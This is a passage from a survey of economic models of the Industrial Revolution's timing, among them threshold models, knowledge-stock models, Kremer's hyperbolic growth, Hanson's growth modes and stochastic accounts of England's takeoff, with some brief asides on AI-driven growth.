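In the simulation, output per worker is constant until the first factories appear and then grows faster and faster. Three generations later, less than 1 per cent of labour and capital remains in the old method. Population growth peaks and falls back to zero about 175 years after the takeoff. Land loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's output in 1870 and 9 per cent in 1990.

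### England from 1245 to 1845

For two decades, nobody had tested the model on a long series of actual productivity data. In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) used the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures for England, which include national income, population, the capital stock and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour, capital and land). They averaged the annual figures over 25 years, used the productivity series as A in the old method, and compared the model's population and income with the historical record.

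| | Hansen and Prescott | Hansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a period | 35 years | 25 years |
| Labour's share, both methods | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Land's share, old method | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Capital's share, old and new method | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.10 and 0.35 |
| Growth of A per period | 3.2% | Clark's data; 0.74% before and after them |
| Growth of B per period | 51.8% | 10% after 1745, 27% from 1895 |
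| Long-run growth of income per head | 2% a year | 1.5% a year |

They also added plagues that cut the size of the next generation by a fifth in every period from 1295 to 1445. The model then reproduces the fall in England's population and follows the swings in income per head quite well. Without plagues, its population is up to three times the actual figure and its income is too low. But when they extended the plagues to 1620, as the history of epidemics would suggest, the model's population between 1550 and 1750 was as little as a third of the actual figure. Even in the main version, population after 1445 grows more slowly than it did in England. Hansen and colleagues concede that something other than plagues and Malthusian forces was at work.

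Factories first appear in 1745, when they employ 12 per cent of labour and 31 per cent of capital. The share of capital is larger because factories use three and a half times as much of it per worker as the old method. By 1895 more than 95 per cent of labour has moved to factories. The takeoff is slower than in the original simulation because B grows by only 10 per cent per period at first. Hansen and colleagues chose that rate to keep population growth rising until at least 1870, as it does in the data.

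Their main conclusion is that the takeoff could not realistically have happened much before the 1700s. The productivity of the old method peaked in the fifteenth century, when plague had also made workers scarce. Labour was therefore expensive, which made the threshold very high. For example, if wages are 50 per cent above normal, capital costs are unchanged and labour's share is 0.65, the threshold rises by 30 per cent. The old method then became less productive, wages fell and the threshold for the new method dropped. According to the paper's introduction, this 300-year stagnation gave factories time to catch up.

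One of its own experiments weakens that explanation. Hansen and colleagues reran the model with the old method continuing to improve slowly after 1445 instead of declining. Firms still adopt the new method in 1745. Population grows larger in this version, which brings wages and the threshold back down. So the old method didn't need to stagnate for firms to switch, because population growth would eventually have lowered the threshold anyway.

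### A date chosen in advance

Hansen and colleagues chose 1745 as an input, constructing the series for B so that firms would first use the new method in that year. For 1745 they set B at 25, the smallest whole number above the threshold for adoption. Their parameters imply a threshold of about 24.8 in the Malthusian steady state, where they also assume England was in 1220. In the model, then, the threshold was about the same in 1220 as in 1745, and factories were missing in 1220 because B was too low, but the model provides no evidence about B.

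Hansen and Prescott write only that B was perhaps growing slowly in earlier periods, but that this is "irrelevant to the computation of an equilibrium". If B had grown by 10 per cent per period all along, it would have been 3.7 in 1245. It could equally have stayed at 15 until the 1720s and then jumped to 25. Population, wages and output before 1745 would be the same in both cases.

This limits the claim about feasibility. The data support the view that a method with a productivity of 25 would have lost money at the fifteenth-century peak, but they don't show whether factories of that time could have been much more productive than that. What historians know about medieval engineering makes it almost certain that they could not, and the calculation adds no further evidence.

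Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke point out that economists using such models usually take the start of growth from historical accounts and then pick parameters that produce it, as Hansen and Prescott did with 1800 for England. They propose estimating the date from farm employment instead. In their version of the model, the share of workers in farming falls at a constant rate once the transition has begun. They estimate that rate from recent data and extrapolate back to the year when everyone would have been a farmer. This gives 1875 for the United States and 1812 for the United Kingdom.

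The American line fits reasonably well, implying that 46 per cent of workers were in farming in 1900, when the actual share was about 40 per cent. The British line implies 84 per cent in 1820, when the actual share was below 40 per cent, so British workers must have begun to leave farming long before 1812. The method also works only in retrospect, because before the transition there is no decline to extend.

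### Why the price of land is different

One price in the model does respond to the future. People save by buying either capital or land, so the two must offer the same return:

price of land today = (next period's rent + next period's price) / r

Here r is what one unit invested in capital returns a period later. Next period's price depends in the same way on the period after that, so today's price reflects all future rents. Once factories spread, rising wages make farming less profitable and rents fall. Buyers who expect this pay less for land in advance. The past therefore cannot determine the price, so Hansen and Prescott try one starting value after another until they find the only one that does not eventually drive the price of land or the stock of capital below zero.

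For this reason, the waiting-time example holds exactly only in the version without capital or a land market. In the full model, people who spend less on land put more into capital, so an expected takeoff can raise output before it happens. The effect must be slight, because output per worker in Hansen and Prescott's simulation stays constant until adoption.

How early the price of land would move depends on how heavily buyers discount the future. With the values for England, capital returns about 2.8 per cent a year in the Malthusian steady state. Nearly half of the value of land then comes from the next period's rent, and only about 7 per cent from rents more than a century away. If everyone knew that land would earn nothing after a hundred years, its price today would be lower by only that 7 per cent, which would be easy to miss among the price changes caused by wars and harvests. A takeoff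 25 years ahead could have a much larger effect.

All this assumes that buyers know when the takeoff will come, because in the model they foresee the whole path of B, including the part that no firm has yet put to use. Real landowners in 1720 did not know this. Investors today may not know when an AI takeoff would come either, so financial prices may be a poor guide to the prospects of AI.

### What the model leaves unexplained

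The main objection is that Hansen and Prescott assume the model's two driving forces instead of explaining them. Technology improves at rates they chose, and population follows a curve they fitted to data. Le Fur places their population curve in the tradition of Solow and Nelson, who simply assumed one in the 1950s. He also notes that Hansen and Prescott used the name "unified growth theory" in their 1998 draft and dropped it from the published article.

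Hansen and Prescott use a fitted population curve because they wanted the model's population to match historical figures, and the curve does this directly. They show in a footnote that a simple choice by parents could produce a relationship of this form, but admit that their theory is "silent" on why population growth eventually falls. They suggest that parents may be investing more in each child, or that factory jobs may be drawing people, especially women, out of work at home.

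Hansen and colleagues say they study the consequences of technical progress, whereas Galor and Weil try to explain progress itself. That division of labour is reasonable, and the simpler approach can show, as the richer models can't, that a takeoff needs neither schooling nor smaller families if a method that does not depend on land becomes profitable. In the English simulation, growth begins more than a century before population growth starts to slow.

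This simplicity is most limiting in the treatment of B. Workers usually improve a method by using it, but B has to rise for centuries before the first factory puts the method to use. Hansen and Prescott describe the early economy as one in which "the stock of useable knowledge is small", which suggests that B grows because people learn more about nature and technique in general. They do not model who acquires that knowledge or why it accumulates.

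## Models in which useful knowledge itself is the hidden stock

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gave an account of where such knowledge comes from in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and the prize organisation credits him with showing that sustained growth needs a continual flow of useful knowledge (Nobel Prize, 2025). His theory has no equations, but several economists have since turned parts of it into growth models in which knowledge builds up separately from the techniques in use.

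### Knowing how nature works and knowing how to make things

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature works. It includes scientific laws and observations, such as the properties of a metal, and people add to it by discovery. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making or doing things, such as recipes, blueprints and procedures, and people add to it by invention.

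*Technology, Growth Theory, and the First Industrial Revolution* (Attar, 2021) explains that inventors can profit from a recipe by keeping it secret and selling what they make with it, whereas a law of nature earns its discoverer nothing directly. People mostly look for such propositional knowledge for reasons other than profit, so it can grow in an economy where nobody can yet profit from inventing anything.

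Each kind of knowledge can also help the other. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) gives the example of the waterwheel. Traditional wheels captured about 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy. In the eighteenth century, engineers such as John Smeaton tested unsettled questions from physics on working models, and improved designs eventually reached 60 to 80 per cent. The engineers started from theories that were mostly wrong but gave them something definite to measure, and the measurements helped to correct the theories.

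Wrong theories could also do harm. Before Galileo, bridges and ships often failed when builders enlarged every part in proportion, because weight grows faster than strength. Mokyr argues that until the eighteenth century the exchange between the two kinds of knowledge did little for technology or even held it back. It became productive when learned societies, encyclopedias and public lectures brought theory and practice together, a change he calls the Industrial Enlightenment.

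Many historians doubt that science mattered so much. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, one of the best-known machines of the period, by tinkering with existing mechanisms, and Econlib notes that it did not depend on any broader scientific principle. Mokyr's own handbook chapter, *Long Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, describes the view that few important inventions, before or after 1800, came directly from great scientific discoveries. One possible reply is that measurement and experiment helped engineers even where the theory was poor, as with the waterwheel. But if workshop measurements are part of the knowledge that prepared the takeoff, a list of scientific discoveries is a poor guide to the size of that stock.

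### Basic knowledge that makes invention cheaper

The most explicit model of this kind is by O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor (2012), in *Luddites, the Industrial Revolution, and the Demographic Transition*, which they published in final form in 2013. They call propositional knowledge "Baconian", after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who argued in 1620 that people should collect knowledge of nature and put it to use. Let B stand for this basic knowledge (and no longer for the productivity of factories, as in the Hansen-Prescott model), and H for the amount of skilled labour. Then

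next B = B × (1 + H)

Skilled workers add to basic knowledge as a by-product of their work, without any thought of profit, and the more people already know, the more they add. Basic knowledge doesn't raise output by itself. It makes research cheaper:

cost of improving a machine = Q^1.5 / B²

Q is the quality of the existing machine, so better machines are harder to improve. An inventor who succeeds can sell the new machine without competition for one period of about 20 years, after which anyone can copy it. The profit depends on the size of the market. For a given quality of machine, it is proportional to the total wages of the workers who would use it, w × L. Invention therefore pays when

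k × w × L ≥ Q^1.5 / B²

where k is a constant that reflects the profit margin. We can rearrange this to find the threshold for basic knowledge:

B ≥ √(Q^1.5 / (k × w × L))

If research costs four times what a new machine would earn, basic knowledge has to double before anyone invents the machine. Until then, as in the Hansen-Prescott model, output per worker doesn't indicate how close the takeoff is. Unlike that model, this one explains the hidden stock's growth by the amount of skilled labour, which a contemporary could at least have tried to count.

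Income stagnates in this model because techniques do not improve at all until basic knowledge reaches the threshold. The model has no land, so population growth does not absorb the gains from better technology as it does in Malthusian models. Its picture of the centuries before 1750 is cruder than theirs, since farming and crafts did improve slowly during that time.

### Why the first machines suited unskilled workers

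O'Rourke and colleagues wanted to explain why industrialization at first reduced the demand for skilled workers and later increased it, a change that other unified models had mostly ignored. The Luddites who broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811 were skilled textile workers, and employers were replacing such workers with machines that women and children could operate. O'Rourke and colleagues cite a study of English parish records, which found that the unskilled share of workers rose from one in five before 1700 to almost half by 1850. In the late nineteenth century, however, the chemical and electrical industries needed more skilled workers.

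In the model, inventors choose between machines for unskilled workers and machines for skilled ones. Both cost the same to develop at first, so inventors begin with the larger market. At the simulation's starting values, unskilled workers earn 0.34 each and supply 0.75 units of labour, a wage bill of 0.255. Skilled workers earn 0.53 and supply 0.32 units, a wage bill of 0.170. The market for machines for unskilled workers is therefore one and a half times as large. At these wages, the first machine for skilled workers would require about 23 per cent more basic knowledge than the first machine for unskilled workers.

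The result holds only if employers can easily replace skilled workers with unskilled ones and vice versa. Otherwise, skilled workers would be paid so much that their total wages would exceed those of unskilled workers despite their small number, and inventors would start with them.

The order of invention then affects family size and schooling. The first machines raise unskilled wages, including what children can earn, so parents have more children and send them to work. Once inventors also improve machines for skilled workers, wages rise faster and parents can more easily afford school fees. In the early nineteenth century, fees could reach one and a half shillings a week, when an English farm worker earned an average of nine shillings and seven pence. Income affects schooling directly, whereas in Galor and Weil's model only the speed of technical change does.

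### What the simulation of Britain reproduces

O'Rourke and colleagues simulated ten periods, covering roughly 1710 to 1910. Machines used by unskilled workers begin to improve in the third period, around 1750, and those used by skilled workers in the sixth, around 1810. Population growth rises and then falls. Schooling and wages rise slowly at first, then faster once both kinds of machine are improving. Income per head grows little in the early decades because population is growing too. All of this resembles what happened in Britain.

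The three economists set the initial level of basic knowledge to make growth start after a few periods, so the model doesn't predict the date of the takeoff. A higher cost of schooling delays it but leaves the sequence of events unchanged. The rate of growth is also set by assumption, because each kind of machine can improve by only 5 per cent per period. In the long run, better machines therefore raise productivity by about a quarter of one per cent a year, far less than incomes actually grew in the late nineteenth century. Allowing several improvements per period makes little difference to the pattern of births, schooling and relative wages, but it shows that the simulation can't explain how fast the takeoff was.

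Two other parts of the comparison are weak. In the model, skilled workers' machines begin to improve well before the industries it associates with them became important historically, though O'Rourke and colleagues point out that new sectors start small. Historians also dispute the data on how much more skilled workers earned than unskilled workers, so the model's path for relative wages is hard to test.

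### Discoveries by accident

Attar (2015), in *Entrepreneurship, knowledge, and the industrial revolution*, attributes the growth of knowledge to entrepreneurs rather than to skilled people, as in O'Rourke and colleagues' model. The economy has a farming sector and a manufacturing sector. Farmers learn by doing, which eventually lets the economy leave the Malthusian trap. Manufacturers do not try to invent better methods while people know little about natural phenomena, but they keep coming across useful facts by accident as they run their businesses. These facts add up until invention is worth attempting, and an industrial revolution begins.

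Escaping the Malthusian trap and starting to industrialise are therefore separate events in this model. Someone who saw an economy escape the trap could not conclude that manufacturers were about to start inventing, because that depends on how much they know about nature. In the 2014 discussion-paper version, Attar adds that some influences on family size could hasten or delay the industrial revolution.

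Attar calls the industrial revolution inevitable. This follows only if people keep making accidental discoveries at a rate that doesn't fall too quickly, and if they don't forget what they discover. If each generation discovered only half as much as the one before, for example, the total would never exceed twice the first generation's discoveries.

### A threshold in the number of scholars

In *Elite Education, Mass Education, and the Transition To Modern Growth*, a discussion paper from the University of Göttingen, Strulik and Werner (2014) point out that most growth models have the whole workforce producing new ideas, although inventors and scientists such as Gutenberg, Galileo and Newton were educated men, mostly from educated families. In their model, a small elite of scholars improves technology by working with it.

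Each generation of scholars adds an amount to practical knowledge that depends on their combined skill, S:

addition to knowledge = S^0.3

Doubling scholarly skill therefore increases the knowledge each generation adds by only 23 per cent. As long as S is constant, every generation adds the same amount to a growing stock, so knowledge keeps growing but its growth rate falls towards zero.

Modern growth requires scholars to do research for profit, and they will do so only if it pays better than other work. In ordinary production, a unit of their skill earns η × Y / S, where Y is total output and η is the share of it that goes to scholars. If one of them moved to research, the same unit would earn δ × (α + η) × (1 − α − η) × Y. Here α is the share of output that goes to ordinary workers, and δ measures how productive research is. Research therefore begins when

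S > η / (δ × (α + η) × (1 − α − η))

Output Y is in both expressions and cancels out. Practical knowledge accumulates during the stagnation, but it raises what scholars earn in production and what they could earn in research by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect when the stagnation ends. With Strulik and Werner's values (α and η both 0.25, and δ 0.42), research begins once S exceeds about 2.4.

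In the model, the elite may never become that large. Children of educated parents gain more from schooling than equally able children of uneducated parents, so where few families are educated, the rest stay uneducated. This state is stable, and only an outside change can end it.

In Sweden the change is compulsory schooling, which began in 1840. Better-educated people live longer in the model, and people who expect to live longer have more reason to study. Able children from uneducated families begin to choose extra schooling around 1860, and their own children grow up in educated homes. About 60 years after the reform, there are enough scholars for research to become profitable. This timing is close to the actual date because Strulik and Werner chose the productivity of research partly to match it.

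England industrialised before most of its children went to school, so Strulik and Werner model its takeoff with a different change. They raise δ from 0.3 to 0.42 in 1760, which lowers the threshold by 29 per cent, and suggest the Enlightenment or a revision of patent law as possible reasons for the rise. They also give England five times as many people as Sweden, because its economy was about five times as large. With that population, England passes the lower threshold at once, while Sweden would not. The masses begin to seek education about a century later, once higher incomes allow them to afford it.

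Energy could be a further requirement. *Energy, Knowledge, and Demo-Economic Development in the Long Run* (Bovari and Court, 2019) combines the growth of knowledge with a move from renewable sources such as wood to fossil fuels. In the model, renewable energy becomes scarce as the economy grows, and new general-purpose technologies (those used across many industries) direct invention towards fuels that had not been profitable to exploit. A society could then have the knowledge but no reason yet to use it. A rising price of firewood might have been a visible sign, but only that wood was scarce, not that people knew how to replace it.

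### Could anyone have measured the stock?

The three models that put knowledge or scholars at the centre disagree about what a contemporary should have tried to measure.

| Model | What adds to knowledge during stagnation | What must be high enough for invention to begin | What a contemporary could have observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Rourke and colleagues | Skilled workers, as a by-product | Basic knowledge, relative to machine quality and the size of the market | Skilled workers and wages |
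| Attar | Entrepreneurs' accidental discoveries | Knowledge of natural phenomena | Some of the discoveries |
| Strulik and Werner | A small educated elite | Scholars' combined skill, relative to the productivity of research | Scholars and their schooling |

Scholars look the easiest to count, but the threshold also depends on how productive research for profit would be, which nobody could have measured before such research began. In the English simulation, δ could be 0.3 "or some other low value" before 1760 without changing the history of output before that date.

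Counting skilled workers would similarly have shown how fast basic knowledge was growing but not how much had accumulated, so two countries with the same number of skilled workers could be at very different distances from the threshold.

Economists have tried to measure knowledge in retrospect. Attar mentions patents from 1661 onwards and numbers of great scientists, but considers reliable measures extremely hard to find. Koschnick went furthest, using a catalogue of about 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800 and a set of patent descriptions. English title pages of the time averaged about 55 words and worked much like abstracts. Koschnick compared the titles using a language model trained on historical texts, and scored a title as innovative if it resembled later publications in its field more than earlier ones.

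Koschnick then asked whether works that drew more on the other kind of knowledge were more innovative than others from the same field and year. In the early seventeenth century they were no more innovative, or even less so. The relationship first became positive around 1740, which fits Mokyr's dates. Drawing on poetry, drama or travel writing had no such association with innovation in scientific and technical works, so a general change in how people wrote is an unlikely explanation. The results are correlations from about 11,000 scientific and technical titles and patents, excluding medicine and the other life sciences.

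Nobody in 1740 could have made this calculation, even with a computer, because a book's innovation score depends on what others published in the following 20 years. Koschnick's method also measures how much the two kinds of knowledge helped each other, not how much of either existed, so it supports Mokyr's account of the exchange between theory and practice better than it supports a model in which a stock reaches a fixed level.

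### Knowledge that disappears or stays unused

The claim of inevitability depends on knowledge surviving. Attar lists several periods of intellectual flourishing that were not followed by an industrial revolution, including those in ancient Greece and in the Islamic world between 800 and 1300. O'Rourke and colleagues acknowledge that people in China and classical antiquity later lost some of what they had learned. Their equation does not allow for such losses, because B can never fall. They defend this assumption as accurate for the period they study, and cite Mokyr's view that modern growth differs from earlier episodes in that useful knowledge stopped getting lost and became ever easier to find.

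Losses of knowledge matter more when knowledge grows slowly. A stock that grows by 1 per cent a year takes about 70 years to recover from losing half its contents. At 0.1 per cent a year, recovery takes about 700 years, so one such disaster every seven centuries would prevent any lasting growth. Ancient societies probably learned slowly and kept few copies of what they wrote, so a takeoff was far from certain for them. Large losses became much less likely once many libraries held copies of printed books.

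Mokyr's exchange between the two kinds of knowledge suggests another reason why earlier periods of progress ended. Suppose a society has equal amounts of both kinds. Each generation forgets 20 per cent of each kind, and each kind gains new knowledge equal to 10 per cent of the other. Both then shrink by 10 per cent per generation. If the gain is 30 per cent instead, both grow by 10 per cent. The threshold in this example is a gain of 20 per cent, however much knowledge the society starts with. With the weaker exchange, even a society that started with ten times as much would eventually lose it. Koschnick's finding that the exchange became positive around 1740 therefore gives Mokyr's theory some support, but it doesn't show whether the exchange was already strong enough to outweigh forgetting.

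People may also fail to apply what they know. Mokyr (2021) argues that Britain owed its superior technical skills mainly to apprenticeship, and a country without craftsmen trained this way might be unable to build what its scholars could design. Mokyr (2005) also points out that promoters of new techniques have to overcome established interests.

The models differ on whether such obstacles can stop a takeoff or only delay it. In O'Rourke and colleagues' model, an obstacle that doubles the cost of research raises the threshold for basic knowledge by about 41 per cent, but basic knowledge grows without limit and eventually crosses the higher threshold. Only an obstacle that removed all of inventors' profits would prevent the takeoff. In Strulik and Werner's model, the elite stays the same size until something outside the model changes, so a modest obstacle can keep the economy below the threshold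 for good.

O'Rourke and colleagues concede that many historians would object to a model that makes the takeoff inevitable. The inevitability comes from the model's assumptions and is not a finding about history, where chance may have had a large part in the timing. They are more confident in the narrower claim that if a takeoff happened at all, its first inventions should have suited unskilled workers, because there were so many of them. Testing that claim requires knowing who used the early machines, but not how much anyone knew about nature.

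## Threshold, smooth acceleration or chance

In all the unified models described so far, growth takes off when parents, firms or inventors start behaving differently at some threshold. Three rival accounts of the same history give the threshold a smaller role or none. In the first, growth accelerates smoothly, and a single relation between the size of the human population and its growth rate holds from the Stone Age to the twentieth century. In the second, growth stays at one rate for a very long time, then moves to a much higher one. In the third, chance matters, so two countries with the same starting conditions can have different histories.

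### Acceleration without a threshold

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the smooth account from two assumptions. The first is Malthus's, that population grows in step with technology. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. If L is population, the two assumptions together give

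growth rate of L = k × L

where k depends on how inventive people are.

The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, or k × L². When L rises by a small amount, 1/L falls by that amount divided by L². So 1/L falls by k every year, and a quantity that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. Call the date T (which stood for land in earlier formulas) and the present t. Then 1/L = k × (T − t), or

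L = 1 / (k × (T − t))

In hyperbolic growth, named after the shape of its curve, population doubles whenever the time left until T halves. With 1,000 years left, the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and the next 125. At T the formula gives an infinite population, so the relation has to fail before then.

For most of its course, hyperbolic growth looks like stagnation. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to population, and a population of a billion grows by 0.5 per cent a year, close to Kremer's estimate. A population of a million grows by 0.0005 per cent, or five people a year in the whole world. A hundred million people add 50,000 a year, and a billion add five million. People are equally inventive and behave the same way in all three cases.

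The point where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards depends on the period the chart covers. A chart of the period from 100,000 to 1,000 years before T differs from one of the period from 1,000 to 10 years before T only in the numbers on its axes. Someone who sees a long flat line followed by a steep rise therefore cannot conclude that anything happened at the bend.

### Kremer's tests

Kremer compared the population growth rate with population size over 37 periods, beginning in one million B.C. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the two would be uncorrelated. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. Population size explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight.

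The relation is much looser in the early figures than these results suggest. According to Kremer's data, population grew by 0.069 per cent a year around 4000 B.C., when there were 7 million people, and by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion. Population was about 430 times as large in the 1960s but grew only 29 times as fast. At half a per cent per billion people, growth in 4000 B.C. should have been less than 0.004 per cent. The error is proportionally large, but at only 0.065 percentage points it is smaller than the ordinary scatter in later centuries and hardly affects the regression.

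Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used figures for world output since 10,000 B.C. and allowed for random shocks. He found that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the world economy therefore raises its growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. The relation is weaker than Kremer's, but growth still accelerates without a threshold.

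Kremer's other test compares regions that had no contact with each other. Around 10,000 B.C., melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The larger regions presumably started with more people, so they should have invented more and become more densely populated by 1500.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
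|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' technology in 1500 followed the same order as their land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Flinders Island, at about 680 square kilometres, also fits, since its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. But the prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low, and five places are a very small sample. Larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors had no effect. Even if the number of inventors does explain the order, Galor and Weil's model has the same link between people and ideas, so this test can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a threshold.

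Population size was a poor guide to growth among countries that did have contact. Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, point out that China's population rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without an industrial revolution, while Britain's had hardly grown in the half century before 1750. Kremer answers that ideas spread between countries, so Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory for the world as a whole, but it means the theory cannot explain why growth took off in one country and not another.

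Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated independently of population. To match the long-run figures, the rate of technological improvement would have had to rise about eightfold with each doubling of technology. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but no such acceleration occurred.

### Why the acceleration ended

In the simple version, population adjusts to technology immediately. In Kremer's fuller version, families respond gradually, so population grows faster only if income is a little higher. As technological progress speeds up, income per head rises slowly until it reaches the level above which richer parents have fewer children. Population can then no longer keep up with technology, so income rises more quickly and births fall.

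World population growth peaked at about 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, when the earlier relation would have implied 2.3 per cent. The richest countries departed from that relation much earlier. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* dates the end of the loop between people and ideas to the demographic transition of about 1880.

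The smooth account therefore also has a threshold, the income at which families begin to shrink, but crossing it ends the acceleration of population instead of starting it. Kremer contrasted his model with those in which an economy either stagnates or grows steadily, and complained that they reduce most of history to stagnation despite the invention of the wheel, the plough and the compass. That criticism is fair for models with two fixed states, such as that of Becker and colleagues, but less fair for Galor and Weil's model, in which technology also speeds up throughout the stagnation.

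### A sequence of growth rates

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted a different pattern to two million years of estimated world output. In Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, the economy grows at a constant rate until a faster-growing way of life becomes large enough to dominate it. If x is output from the old mode and y output from the new one, total output is

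(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the change from one to the other more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | a for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million B.C. | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | 0.094 |

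The world economy has never grown fast enough to double every 6.3 years. Hanson put its actual doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years. In this fit, the move to industry was only half complete in 2020.

Hanson calls the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smooth, but the change to farming took longer in years. It is sharp only relative to farming's slow growth. With these values of a, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to get from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the hunting and farming rates, and about 430 years to cover the same part of the transition to industry. The first period is less than three farming doublings, while the second is 67 industrial doublings, which are much shorter.

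Hanson suggests reasons why the faster modes didn't start earlier. One is that each becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would be a threshold. Another is that a larger economy has more chances of starting a new mode by luck. Either a threshold or luck could therefore produce the sequence of growth rates.

It also suggests another way the preparation for a takeoff could be hidden. The new mode may already be growing at its own fast rate while it is too small to affect the total. Hanson's tentative example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Someone in 1750 could have counted the journals, but it would have been hard to know that they were important, because many things grow fast for a while and Hanson notes that nearly all of them slow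 down once the size of the economy limits them.

Hanson's formula misses the data by an average of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect it to fit better. The number of modes also depends on how they are combined. When Hanson simply added them up, he needed a fourth mode, which doubled every 58 years and became dominant in 1730, and which he found hard to identify. In the abstract of the final version, he gives both fits and reports that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

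### Can the early figures tell a curve from steps?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concludes that growth probably did not accelerate smoothly over the long run. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined several archaeological data sets, and most showed no clear hyperbolic pattern. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long, smooth acceleration.

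In the data in Kremer's appendix, whether population growth accelerated before 1500 depends largely on the estimate for A.D. 1. His main source gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 B.C., 170 million in A.D. 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averages 0.037 per cent a year in the first period and 0.061 per cent in the second, which looks like acceleration. But the appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, with midpoints of 300 million in A.D. 1 and 510 million in 1500. With Durand's figures for these two dates, growth averages 0.043 per cent a year before A.D. 1 and 0.035 per cent after, so the acceleration disappears.

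Kremer checked his result against Durand's figures and two other series, and population predicted growth in all of them. The check provides limited reassurance, because all of the series include the large, well-documented rise in growth after 1700. In each, growth was slow when there were few people and fast when there were many, which would also be true if growth had risen in a single step.

A reply to Garfinkel on the same page accepts that the figures for A.D. 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but argues that discarding them does not favour steps. Growth kept rising after 1500, where the data are better, and three constant rates fit that period badly. A model with more parameters also needs stronger evidence. Both are good arguments against an abrupt step, but weaker ones against a single transition lasting several centuries, which Hanson's fit shows for industry and most unified models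 produce.

### Did it have to happen?

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, a 2001 paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, presents a model that combines the loop between people and ideas with the share of output that inventors receive. Roodman considers it the most thorough attempt to fit a model of this type to historical data, which Jones starts in 25,000 B.C.

Kremer's paper uses a more general equation for invention, taken from earlier work by Jones, that shows when the loop accelerates. If land earns a third of output, 1 per cent more people on the same land lowers income per head by about a third of 1 per cent, so technology has to improve by that much to restore the old income. The loop therefore speeds up if the returns to research (the percentage gain in technology from 1 per cent more cumulative research) exceed one third. If the returns are lower, each addition to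 the population makes the next one harder to support, growth slows, and no takeoff follows without outside help.

Kremer assumed that technology in modern economies improves by 2 per cent a year while population grows by 1 per cent, which implies returns of 2, far above one third. But Garfinkel warns that newer data on one of the model's main parameters may no longer imply hyperbolic growth. So even in the smooth account, a takeoff is inevitable only if a parameter whose value economists still dispute is high enough.

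The second part of Jones's model affects when the takeoff happens. According to Mokyr and Voth, Jones concluded that better enforcement of inventors' property rights was the most important single cause of the takeoff. Kremer's simple equation roughly shows why rewards could matter more than a temporary loss of people. The time left until T is 1 / (k × L). If poor rewards make people half as inventive, k halves, and a wait of 400 years becomes 800. A plague that kills half the population also halves L, but the techniques survive, so the survivors are richer and their numbers recover. The plague can delay growth by at most the time this recovery takes, while poor rewards slow invention for as long as they last.

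Historians have reason to doubt that rewards for inventors improved early enough to explain how growth began. Voigtländer and Voth (2006), in *Why England?*, argue that England protected intellectual property poorly before the nineteenth century and that few inventors earned much from their inventions. Better protection could still have helped growth to continue.

### England's chances

Voigtländer and Voth treat the escape from stagnation as a matter of probability. In their model, harvests vary at random, and after a run of good ones people have money left over for manufactured goods. Manufacturing uses more capital than farming, and a larger stock of capital contains more specialised machines, which raise productivity. If population growth does not use up the gain, the economy keeps growing. A larger country has no advantage in this model, so China's size is not evidence against the model.

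They set the model to match England in 1700, when 23 per cent of workers in farming and manufacturing were in manufacturing, and ran it 1,000 times over 150 years. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the median results.

| Simulated England | Growth of income per head, a year | Share of workers in manufacturing, 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual starting conditions | 0.34% | 49% |
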